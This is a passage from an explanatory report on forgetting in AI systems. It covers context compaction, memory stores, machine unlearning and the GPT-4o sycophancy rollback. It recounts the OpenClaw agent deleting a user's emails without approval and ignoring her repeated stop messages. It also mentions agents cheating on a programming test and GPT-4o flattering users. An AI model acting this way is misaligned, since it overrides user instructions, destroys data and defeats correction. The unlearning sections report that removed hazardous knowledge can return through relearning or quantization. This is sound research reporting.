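*F*(*j*) = max *R*(*i*, *j*) − *R*(*K*, *j*), over all stages *i* before *K*

As before, *R*(*i*, *j*) is the score on task *j* after stage *i*, and *K* is the latest stage. Backward transfer, the measure used in the eight-method comparison, instead compares the current score with the score straight after training on the task. If a model scores 85% straight after training, 90% one stage later and 60% now, its forgetting is 30 points (90 − 60) and its backward transfer is −25 points (60 − 85).

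In an invented example, the shop's model answers 90% of refund questions correctly. The shop then trains it on delivery questions, and its refund score drops to 60%. Fine-tuning the model on ten refund examples raises the score to 88%, recovering 28 of the 30 lost points.

Ten examples can't cover damaged goods, gifts, part payments and everything else customers ask about. Most of what produced the right answers must therefore have survived the delivery training, and the examples made it available again. In terms of the gates, access failed but preservation held. The shop can check this by giving the same ten examples to a model that never had the refund training. If that model improves by only five points, the examples taught little by themselves. If it also reaches 88%, refunds are easy to learn, and the recovery isn't evidence that anything survived.

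Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, propose routinely measuring retention this way. They trained small image classifiers on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks and tested every saved version on every task, first without further training and then after training on one, two, five or ten examples. Without the examples, networks with no protection against forgetting often scored close to chance on earlier tasks. After five examples, they nearly regained their earlier accuracy and came close to the accuracy of networks that had replayed old data throughout training. The examples helped much more on earlier tasks than on tasks the networks had not yet learned, which is the comparison the shop needs. Inamdar and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was at least partly a failure of retrieval.

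They also measure how quickly a model improves with each example. They rescale its errors so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, then take the average height of the resulting curve. Suppose two models both go from 40% errors to 10% after two examples, but after the first example one is at 15% and the other at 35%. The quicker model scores about 0.33 and the slower one 0.67. On this measure, replay seemed to make networks slower to adapt to new tasks than networks trained without protection.

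A network that fails an old task may still hold information about it. To check, researchers can freeze the network and train a simple classifier on its activations, the numbers it computes from each input. If the classifier gets the right answers, the information is still there. Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites research that found such information even where performance had dropped. Several other papers found the worst interference in the layers that turn activations into answers, so retraining those layers alone recovered the old tasks fairly easily.

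Lampinen also points to evidence that larger models forget less, partly because the gradients for different tasks overlap less in wide networks. When training takes a step to reduce the loss on a new task, the loss on the old task changes by approximately

Δ*L*(old) ≈ −η × *g*(old) · *g*(new)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the sum is negative and the old loss rises. If they are at right angles, the sum is zero and a small step barely changes the old loss. A network with more weights has more room for gradients that don't interfere.

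Pretraining, the first long stage of training on varied data, also reduces forgetting, and the benefit grows with model size. Lampinen argues that developers could not train language models in several very different stages if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one. He accepts that some interference remains, and the language models that Luo and colleagues studied did lose abilities during fine-tuning. The few-example results come from small image classifiers, so we can't infer from them how much of that loss ten examples would repair. Recoverable forgetting still harms a customer who asks about a refund before anyone has supplied the examples.

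### Forgetting within a conversation

Information can also drop out of the context while the weights stay the same. The crudest way is truncation, where the program discards the oldest messages once a conversation grows too long. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, put an instruction in the first message of conversations of about 100,000 tokens and then kept only the last five turns. Almost none of the instructions survived. Truncation is a failure of preservation unless the program keeps a log elsewhere.

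A model can also fail to use text that is still in its context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models underuse material in the middle of a long input, and that they do worse as inputs grow even when the relevant information is present. These are failures of utilisation, because the information was preserved and accessible. A tester can confirm such a failure by repeating the passage at the end of the context and checking that the right behaviour returns.

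Most agents that work for hours rely on compaction. When the context is nearly full, the program uses a model to summarise the work so far, discards the full history and continues from the summary. The model has to predict what will matter later, and it can leave out an instruction without anyone noticing.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described such a loss in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction. She wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

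The agent began deleting emails, and one of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep. Yue wrote from her phone, "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going until she ran to the computer and killed its processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's later admission that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

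Compaction is Yue's own diagnosis, and it may be only part of the cause. When she asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. This is weak evidence that the rule had survived, because her question restated it and the model could have just agreed. But the loss of an earlier instruction does not explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in command consisting of the plain message "stop". Each of her messages contained other words. She had also removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might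 have missed something.

OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that the program summarises older messages and keeps recent ones intact. The full history stays on disk, so compaction changes only what the model reads next. If Yue's diagnosis is right, her instruction was still on her computer while the agent deleted her emails, but it was no longer in the text the model read.

After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. Other products also treat files and chat differently. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, reloads most of its startup material after compaction, but an instruction that exists only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it.

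### How much compaction loses

Wang and colleagues recreated the inbox case with the model gpt-oss-120b, using the same kind of compaction prompt as in the incident. They ran 100 sessions in which a user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. The agent made no unauthorised deletions before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

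The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries lacked the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries included it (8%). This supports Yue's explanation as one way such accidents can happen. When the researchers restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Those are failures of utilisation, in which the agent had the instruction but didn't follow it, and a better summary alone might not prevent them.

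In a larger test, the researchers inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. Summaries of shorter histories kept far more. In one set of tool-using sessions, the best results were around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. Repeating an instruction or marking it as important helped somewhat. It worked far better to have a separate small model read only the user's messages, keep a list of instructions and add the list to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the instructions in all three settings.

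Losses were milder in real sessions. Salle and colleagues used a language model to extract 269 requirements from 44 coding sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. A second model, used as a judge, gave a figure nearer 75%. Many of the requirements were features that the user wanted built, and the summaries dropped only 6.2% of those. They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often rediscover a requested feature from the code it has already written, but the code may contain no sign that the user forbade changes to a certain file.

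These sessions also differ from the tests by Wang and colleagues, who mostly used smaller open models and often placed one instruction at the start of a long, unrelated history. The two retention rates therefore don't contradict each other. Both studies suggest that restrictions on an agent's conduct are at particular risk of being forgotten.

Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. In one programming test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although each summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a dropped rule cannot return. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the later averages cover only runs with many compactions. Across all compactions, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked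 2.73 rules on average, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

Test scores may not reveal any of this. For the two models with the larger context windows, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compacting earlier or later had no measurable effect on task performance. Losing the rules doesn't explain why some agents began to cheat, because they started before the first compaction.

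### Forgetting in stored records

An agent can stop using a record that nobody has changed or deleted. Suppose an employee saves a note in March saying that if a parcel goes to the wrong address, the 30 days should be counted from when the customer receives it. For each request, the system passes the five most similar records to the model. At first the note scores 0.82 for similarity and ranks second. By autumn, 30 newer refund cases score higher, so the note ranks 32nd and the agent never reads it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting". The record passes the preservation gate but fails at access. Removing near-duplicates could bring it back into the top five.

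Summaries can do more permanent damage. To save space, the system might merge the note with several others into "Refunds run for 30 days after delivery". If it then deletes the originals, the exception for misdelivered parcels is gone, and no search will find it. This is a failure of preservation, even though a record about refunds still exists. The paper recommends linking each summary to the events behind it, so that someone can check a general rule and restore details that turn out to matter.

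Keeping an outdated record can also cause errors. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days but leaves an old note about 30 days in the store, the agent may find the note, follow it and wrongly refuse a refund on day 45. The first three gates work, and the failure appears only at effect. Deleting the note would prevent this, but an employee may still need it to settle a complaint about a refund refused before the change. Marking when the old rule stopped applying is better. Graphiti, a memory system that the paper cites, tracks when a fact was valid separately from whether its record is still stored.

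A newer record isn't always better. A note about a refund on day 45 may reflect a new policy, an employee's mistake or a misdelivered parcel. If the evidence doesn't show which, the paper suggests keeping the competing records with their sources.

To measure forgetting in a memory system, the paper compares the gain from a piece of experience straight away with the gain after a delay *d* and an amount *m* of further experience:

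retained share = Δ(*d*, *m*) / Δ(0)

Each gain is the difference in performance between an agent with the experience and an otherwise identical agent without it. If a new note raises the success rate on misdelivered parcels by 20 percentage points at first and by 5 after 500 more cases, the agent has retained 25% of the gain. If the note never helped, the agent failed to learn rather than forgot, and the percentage is meaningless.

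The paper also offers the untested hypothesis that the least reliable gate limits the result. Suppose that 95% of useful records survive, the search finds 40% of those, the agent uses 90% of what it finds, and 90% of those uses help. Then only about 31% of the useful records improve a decision (0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90). Preserving every record would raise this to 32%, whereas doubling the search's success rate would raise it to 62%. A bigger store could even worsen the result, because more records would compete for the same five places.

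### Accidents and deliberate removal

Builders also make systems forget on purpose. They can delete a record, set it to expire, or suppress it by lowering its rank in searches. The paper recommends a reversible method when a record may still prove useful and the builder is allowed to keep it. To make weights forget, builders use machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on chosen data.

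| Kind of forgetting | What happens | Can the behaviour return? | Where it can return from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | New training, truncation or a summary destroys something useful | Only if a copy survives or someone teaches it again | An old checkpoint, a saved conversation, the original records or new training |
| Failed access | The knowledge or record still exists, but the system doesn't reach it | Yes, often quickly | The same store, after a few examples or a better search |
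| Suppression | An instruction, filter or lower search rank stops the behaviour from showing | Yes | The same store, once the block lapses or a request gets round it |
| Deletion | A person or program removes a record or file | Not from that record, but possibly from copies | Backups, summaries or skills made from the record, and weights trained on it |
| Unlearning | A developer changes the weights to remove the influence of chosen data | Possibly | Traces left in the weights, or records and documents that put the information back into the context |

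## How does machine unlearning remove knowledge from weights, and does the removal last?

In version A of the refund example, the shop fine-tuned its model on old support chats. Suppose a customer in those chats, Mara Quill, asks the shop to delete her data. The shop can erase the chats from its disks in a minute, but that doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may still reveal which city she lives in.

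Machine unlearning would change those weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on Mara's chats. Her chats are the forget set, the data whose influence should disappear. The retain set is the data on which the model should perform as well as before.

### What perfect unlearning would mean

Retraining from scratch without Mara's chats would give the shop the model it wants. But training is partly random, because the weights start at random values and the examples usually arrive in a random order. Two runs on the same data end with different weights, so the formal definition compares probabilities. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the forget set, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call unlearning exact when, for every set *S* of possible weights,

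P[ *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S* ] = P[ *A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S* ]

On the left, the shop trains on everything and then unlearns, while on the right it never trains on Mara's chats. If the two sides are always equal, someone who inspects the weights can only guess which the shop did. Giving the same answers to a list of test questions is a much weaker condition. Approximate guarantees allow a small gap, for example by letting the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is about 10% when ε = 0.1.

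The definition concerns the influence of particular data, so a model can satisfy it and still keep an ability it also learned from other data. If the shop's model perfectly unlearned every chat in which staff approved a late refund, it might still approve one, because it learned from thousands of other chats to keep customers happy. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give a real example from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained the model only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model could still draw something very like him, because the licensed images included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

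Researchers who want to remove a dangerous ability therefore define unlearning differently. Their forget set is a collection of examples of the ability, which need not come from the original training data. They judge the removal by how well the model can perform the ability after someone has tried to restore it.

For a single fact, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter standard. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance differences. In symbols,

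*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here θ is the original set of weights, *Y* is the answer and *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much information the unlearned weights contain about the answer. The standard makes sense only for answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

### Retraining only the affected part

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a method of exact unlearning that takes less computation than full retraining. It requires the builder to prepare for deletion requests before training starts.

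The shop would divide its chats into, say, ten shards and train a separate model on each. It would add each shard's data in five slices and save a checkpoint after each slice. When a customer asks a question, all ten models answer and the system combines their answers by vote or average.

Suppose Mara's chats are all in the fourth slice of shard 3. The shop deletes them, reloads the checkpoint from after the third slice and repeats the training from there. The other nine models were never trained on her chats, so they stay as they are. The removal is exact because no remaining weight ever depended on her data.

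The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 customers with data in randomly chosen shards ask for deletion, each shard has about a 12% chance of containing none of their data (0.9²⁰), so the shop has to retrain nearly nine of the ten models on average. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which can make it less accurate, and the checkpoints take up storage.

The method is mostly impractical for large language models. Bogen and colleagues point out that it cannot work on a model that has already gone through ordinary training, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and that it is very expensive at that scale. Most research on language models therefore adjusts the finished weights.

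### What the approximate methods reward

Unlearning usually fine-tunes the model with a loss that has one term for the forget set and another for the retain set. An invented example shows how the methods differ. The forget question is "Which city does Mara Quill live in?", and the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to Leeds (the correct answer), 0.06 to York, 0.03 to Hull and 0.01 to "I don't know". The retain question is "How long is the refund period?", and the correct answer is 30 days.

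| Method | Forget term | Retain term | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | ln *p*(Leeds) | −α ln *p*(30 days) | Making Leeds as unlikely as possible and 30 days as likely as possible |
| KL minimisation | ln *p*(Leeds) | λ × KL divergence from the old model's answers | Making Leeds unlikely while leaving refund answers as they were |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | (2/β) ln[1 + (*p*(Leeds)/*p*(old)(Leeds))^β] | Optional; often the one in gradient difference | Making Leeds much less likely than before, with a weaker push as it falls |
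| Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | ‖*h* − *cu*‖² | α‖*h* − *h*(old)‖² | Scrambling the model's internal states on Mara's question and preserving them on the refund question |

**Gradient difference** reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set. That loss is −ln *p* for the right answer, so training now lowers ln *p*, which makes the answer less likely. This forget term is −0.11 when *p*(Leeds) is 0.9, −4.61 at 0.01 and −9.21 at 0.0001. Because the term has no minimum, training can keep lowering it indefinitely, and the updates can eventually damage the model's ability to write at all. The retain term is meant to prevent this.

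**KL minimisation** uses the same forget term, but its retain term compares the model's predictions with those it made before unlearning. If the model originally gave 30 days a probability of 0.9 and 14 days 0.1, gradient difference would reward raising the probability of 30 days to 1, whereas KL minimisation rewards keeping both probabilities where they were.

In **NPO**, the forget term can't fall below zero, and the push weakens as the answer's probability *p* drops below its value in the original model, *p*(old). With β = 1, the push is 2*p*/(*p* + *p*(old)) times as strong as in gradient difference. If *p*(Leeds) starts at 0.9, this factor falls from 1 to 0.18 when *p*(Leeds) reaches 0.09, and to 0.02 when *p*(Leeds) reaches 0.009.

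In tests that Xu and colleagues describe, NPO removed fictional facts from Llama-2-7B-Chat and damaged other answers less than methods based on plain gradient ascent did. Increasing the weight of the retain term improved both forgetting and general performance up to a point, but increasing it further made forgetting worse.

**RMU** trains the network to push its activations for forget examples towards *cu*, so the later layers receive a signal that has little to do with Mara. In the formulas, *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* sets its length. RMU protects only the knowledge that the retain set covers, so poorly chosen retain examples can leave other knowledge exposed to damage.

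The forget terms of the first three methods also explain why unlearning can produce a false answer instead of an admission of ignorance. Suppose that training lowers only the score for Leeds until its probability is 0.01. The other answers keep their proportions and share the remaining 0.99, so York rises to 0.59, Hull to 0.30 and "I don't know" to only 0.10. The model's most likely answer is now that Mara is in York. Real training changes the other scores too, but these forget terms do not favour an admission of ignorance. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed that models fabricated answers rather than refusing after each of these three methods.

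A developer can instead train the model to reply "I don't know", a standard method that *K-Bench* (2026) includes. This stops the model from naming a false city, but it may only train the model to withhold the answer. It also differs from what the formal definition requires, because a model that had never seen Mara's chats might well guess London, and copying that guess would count as perfect unlearning. A shop that wants honest answers needs to train for honesty separately.

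Some methods that researchers call unlearning alter the model's input, activations or output rather than its weights. According to *K-Bench*, these methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. This report classifies them as suppression.

### How researchers measure success

TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it unlearn some of the authors. In one standard version, the forget set is 200 questions about ten authors, and the other 3,800 questions test what the model should retain. Because no real text mentions these authors, researchers can build an ideal model for comparison by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on only the other 190 authors.

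TOFU's "truth ratio" compares the probability a model assigns to altered, false answers with the probability it assigns to a reworded true answer. It can show that a model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer even when it no longer uses the original wording.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A successful unlearning method should lower a model's accuracy on these questions towards the 25% expected from guessing, while keeping its score level on a general knowledge test such as MMLU. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and don't measure whether someone could cause harm with the model's help. MUSE uses books and news articles to test several things, including whether the model still reproduces the unlearned text and whether an outsider can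 tell that the text was in its training data.

Which unlearning method ranks best can depend on which aims are scored. Xu and colleagues describe OpenUnlearning, a comparison of methods on TOFU, in which gradient difference suppressed the forgotten answers strongly but did badly on privacy because it moved too far from the reference model. Leaving privacy out of the score reversed the ranking in the method's favour. In the case of Mara's question, if the model gives Leeds a far lower probability than similar cities, someone who can see the probabilities may suspect that the shop removed Leeds, and so learn where she lives.

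All these scores measure how a model answers questions. To find out whether the knowledge is still in the weights, researchers use a relearning test, in which they train the model briefly on related data and see how fast the removed ability returns. The idea is the same as with the shop's ten refund examples, but here the ability was removed deliberately.

### Knowledge that came back

If researchers retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to forget, it may learn them again from scratch, so its correct answers don't show whether the knowledge was ever removed. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing the year of one event shouldn't help with another,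 so correct answers to these questions must come from knowledge that the unlearning left behind.

They used mainly Llama 3 8B and tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They counted only versions whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5%. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

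For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing raises both the original and the recovered accuracy. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. If guessing alone would score 25%, the model would still have regained about 83% of its advantage over chance.

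Retraining brought back a large part of the forgotten years even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, so the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the result.

The result was different for random birthdays of invented people, which the model had learned in a short fine-tuning stage. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so there was little sign that the knowledge had survived. After unlearning with RMU, much of the knowledge came back. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be stored more shallowly and be easier to remove, which would help a shop that wanted to unlearn its own old chats. However, this was only one dataset. The result also suggests that benchmarks such as TOFU, which also test facts learned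 through fine-tuning, can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is.

To check that the test can find hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. A low score after retraining is less conclusive than a high one, because a method might hide each fact in a different way and another kind of training might still recover it. The test also works only for separate facts, not for an ability such as writing code, which can't be divided into independent parts.

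Knowledge can also return without further training. Companies often quantize a model, meaning they store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that one unlearned model's retention of the supposedly forgotten knowledge rose to about 89% after quantization.

Quantization can undo unlearning because unlearning usually changes the weights very little. Larger changes would damage other abilities. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.512 to 0.498. If the company then quantizes the model by rounding every weight to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. When this happens to most of the weights, the quantized model is nearly the same as if the company had never unlearned anything. A developer who tests only the full model therefore can't tell whether the quantized release still has the knowledge.

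These results date from 2024, but the problem remained in 2026. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites the 88% figure as a sign that unlearning methods hide knowledge, and looks for an update that would resist retraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also restore removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure drives this. If so, a developer who checked new training data only for forbidden topics could miss the texts most likely to undo the unlearning. This matters especially for systems that keep learning after release, because each weight update could bring the knowledge back.

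### Two models with the same answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better loss function could solve the problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean. They also trained an ideal model of the same design on the English text alone.

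They then trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the ideal model learned it. The same happened in an arithmetic test, where the models were supposed to add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

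In a further test, a network with random initial weights copied the same ideal model. Its answers matched just as well, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model did. All three models gave nearly the same answers, so the difference in relearning speed must have come from what was in the weights before the copying began. Losses that reward only the right outputs, such as gradient difference and NPO, therefore can't guarantee removal, however closely the outputs match.

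This suggests that developers could follow an ordinary unlearning method, which may only suppress the knowledge, with distillation, which trains a new network on the suppressed model's outputs. The new network has no access to knowledge that remains in the old model's weights but doesn't appear in its outputs. In these experiments, distilled models resisted relearning far better than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some were nearly as resistant as a model that had never seen the forget set.

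Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper method called UNDO, which only partly damages the old one:

*w*(damaged) = (1 − α) × *w*(suppressed) + α × β × *N*

*N* is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old weight to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 would give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damaged copy by training it to match the suppressed model's outputs. A larger α makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

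The results were weaker on a more realistic task. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced removal and general performance about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little text for the repair, only 0.015% as much as in the model's original training. Their explanation is plausible but untested, so the strong results so far apply to small models with cleanly separated skills.

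A distilled network also can't improve on its teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU left a model with 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose. A method that makes the model's answers as random as possible left it with 80% and 1.3%. The network distilled from the RMU model was correspondingly less resistant to relearning.

### Filtering the data before training

Filtering is the simplest approach in principle. The developer removes the unwanted material before training, so the model never learns from it. Researchers use a model trained on filtered data as the standard for judging unlearning. Such a model can still learn the missing material from later training, as the English-only model did when it trained on Korean. A good unlearning method therefore makes relearning as slow as learning for the first time, but can't prevent it.

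Deeb and Roger, like Lee and colleagues, consider filtering impractical for the vast datasets behind leading models because someone has to find every relevant passage. Filtering was perfect in the language experiment only because Korean text is easy to tell from English. Dangerous chemistry is harder to separate from the chemistry in a school textbook. Unlearning followed by distillation needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, so a developer who can't label everything might prefer it. Filtering also can't help with a model that already exists unless the developer retrains it.

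### Sturdier methods in 2026

Besides distillation, Xu and colleagues describe several methods that try to make the removal itself more durable. One of them, LAU, alternates between searching for changes to the model's internal states that bring the knowledge back and training the model to withstand them. The search takes extra computation, and a model that withstands the changes it was trained against may not withstand others.

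PISCES looks for directions in the weights that correspond to a concept and edits them. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it affected unrelated knowledge less and resisted relearning better than the methods in its comparison, though it removed only slightly more of the target concept. It can edit only the directions it finds, so any part of the concept stored in the attention layers, which it doesn't examine, survives.

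ReGLU limits unlearning to a small adapter and steers its updates away from the directions that matter for the retain set. It lowered average accuracy on the biology and security questions of WMDP to 35.1%, about ten points above guessing, compared with 38.1% for a rival method. The model kept at least 95% of its original general knowledge score.

Most tests apply one deletion request to one model, but a company may receive new requests every week. Xu and colleagues warn that later updates can restore what earlier ones removed and that small losses in general ability can add up. They recommend retesting old requests after every new one and after any further fine-tuning. The shop would then ask its model about Mara each time it made the model unlearn another customer, and would have to keep enough information about her to write the question.

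### Can unlearning do what policymakers want?

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that better algorithms alone won't make unlearning a general solution for privacy, copyright or safety. Their central objection is that people use "unlearning" to mean both removing data and preventing outputs, although doing one doesn't achieve the other. A model may stop naming Mara's city while its weights still contain it. If the shop retrains the model without her chats, it may still infer where she lives from data about similar customers and whatever a user tells it about her.

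Choosing the forget set is also difficult. A request to remove Spiderman could cover only official pictures, or also children in Halloween costumes, comic books in general, and anything red and blue. If the set is too narrow, the model can still draw him from what remains, but a broad set also destroys knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. Chemistry poses the same problem because formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from what schools teach.

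Even perfect unlearning removes information only from the model. A user can paste the missing information into the context, and the model can reason about it as if it had never been removed. Shumailov and colleagues, cited by Bogen and colleagues, call this "ununlearning". An innocent answer may also supply the one detail that a user with bad intentions lacks, which developers can't foresee when they change the weights.

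Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require complete removal if the knowledge is hard enough to reach, but they note that developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists people who try to get round its refusals. They prefer removal as a target because a relearning test can check it more reliably. This argument is strongest for models with public weights, since anyone can retrain them. For a closed model, where the company controls access and can filter outputs, suppression may be good enough for many purposes.

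In 2024 Bogen and colleagues thought it unlikely that technical methods would improve much soon, but within a year distillation into a fresh network could remove Korean almost as thoroughly as if the model had never learned it. The distillation researchers knew exactly what counted as Korean, though, so their result doesn't help a developer decide what counts as Spiderman. It also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing facts.

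Bogen and colleagues do see a use for unlearning alongside other tools, such as output filters and rules on acceptable use. They suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts for a particular purpose, and that researchers test each method against that purpose. They also point out that these tools can conflict. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so a company may need to keep information in one part of its system that it has removed from another.

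Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone who claims to have removed something state which parts of the system were tested, how, and how long after the removal. For example, "the model no longer answers questions about Mara" is a much weaker claim than "a relearning test found no trace of her", and both concern only the weights.

### Use in leading models

The experiments in this section used models with between 100 million and about 8 billion weights, most of them openly available. They don't establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other company has used unlearning in a leading released model. The published examples that Deeb and Roger tested came from researchers, including a version of Zephyr-7B to which the inventors of RMU had applied their own method. Retraining that model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

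Developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so a company could adopt the distillation method with little extra work by adding an unlearning step first. Outsiders who can only send questions to a closed model can't tell removed knowledge from a well-trained refusal, so they would depend on the company to publish a relearning test of the version it deploys.

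## How are unwanted habits removed from weights, prompts and skill files?

When Mara Quill asks the shop to delete her data, the shop can list the chats she appears in, but it has no such list for a habit, which is a tendency to act a certain way across many situations. In version A of the refund example, the model learned to approve late refunds from a large set of transcripts, most of which also taught it something useful, such as how to word an apology. Xu and colleagues point out that an ability may come from records that nobody can identify, so a request to remove it may not correspond to any specific part of the training data. With reinforcement learning, there may be no suspect text at all, because the model wrote the answers itself and the habit came from the scores.

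The aim is also different. The shop never wants its model to name Mara's city, but it wants the model to keep approving refunds for customers who ask on day 20. So a test of whether a habit is gone needs cases where the behaviour would be right as well as cases where it would be wrong.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please users and agree with them. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

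During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

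As an invented example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts 0.3 times as much as quality, the frank reply wins 0.92 to 0.77. If approval counts 0.8 times as much, the flattering reply wins 1.22 to 1.12, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

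OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, describes this as a temporary fix. On Monday OpenAI began a rollback, restoring an earlier saved version of the weights. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

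OpenAI also reported that users' saved memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Rolling back the weights does not change those memories, so users whose memories encouraged flattery may have seen less improvement than others.

### Grok's extra instructions

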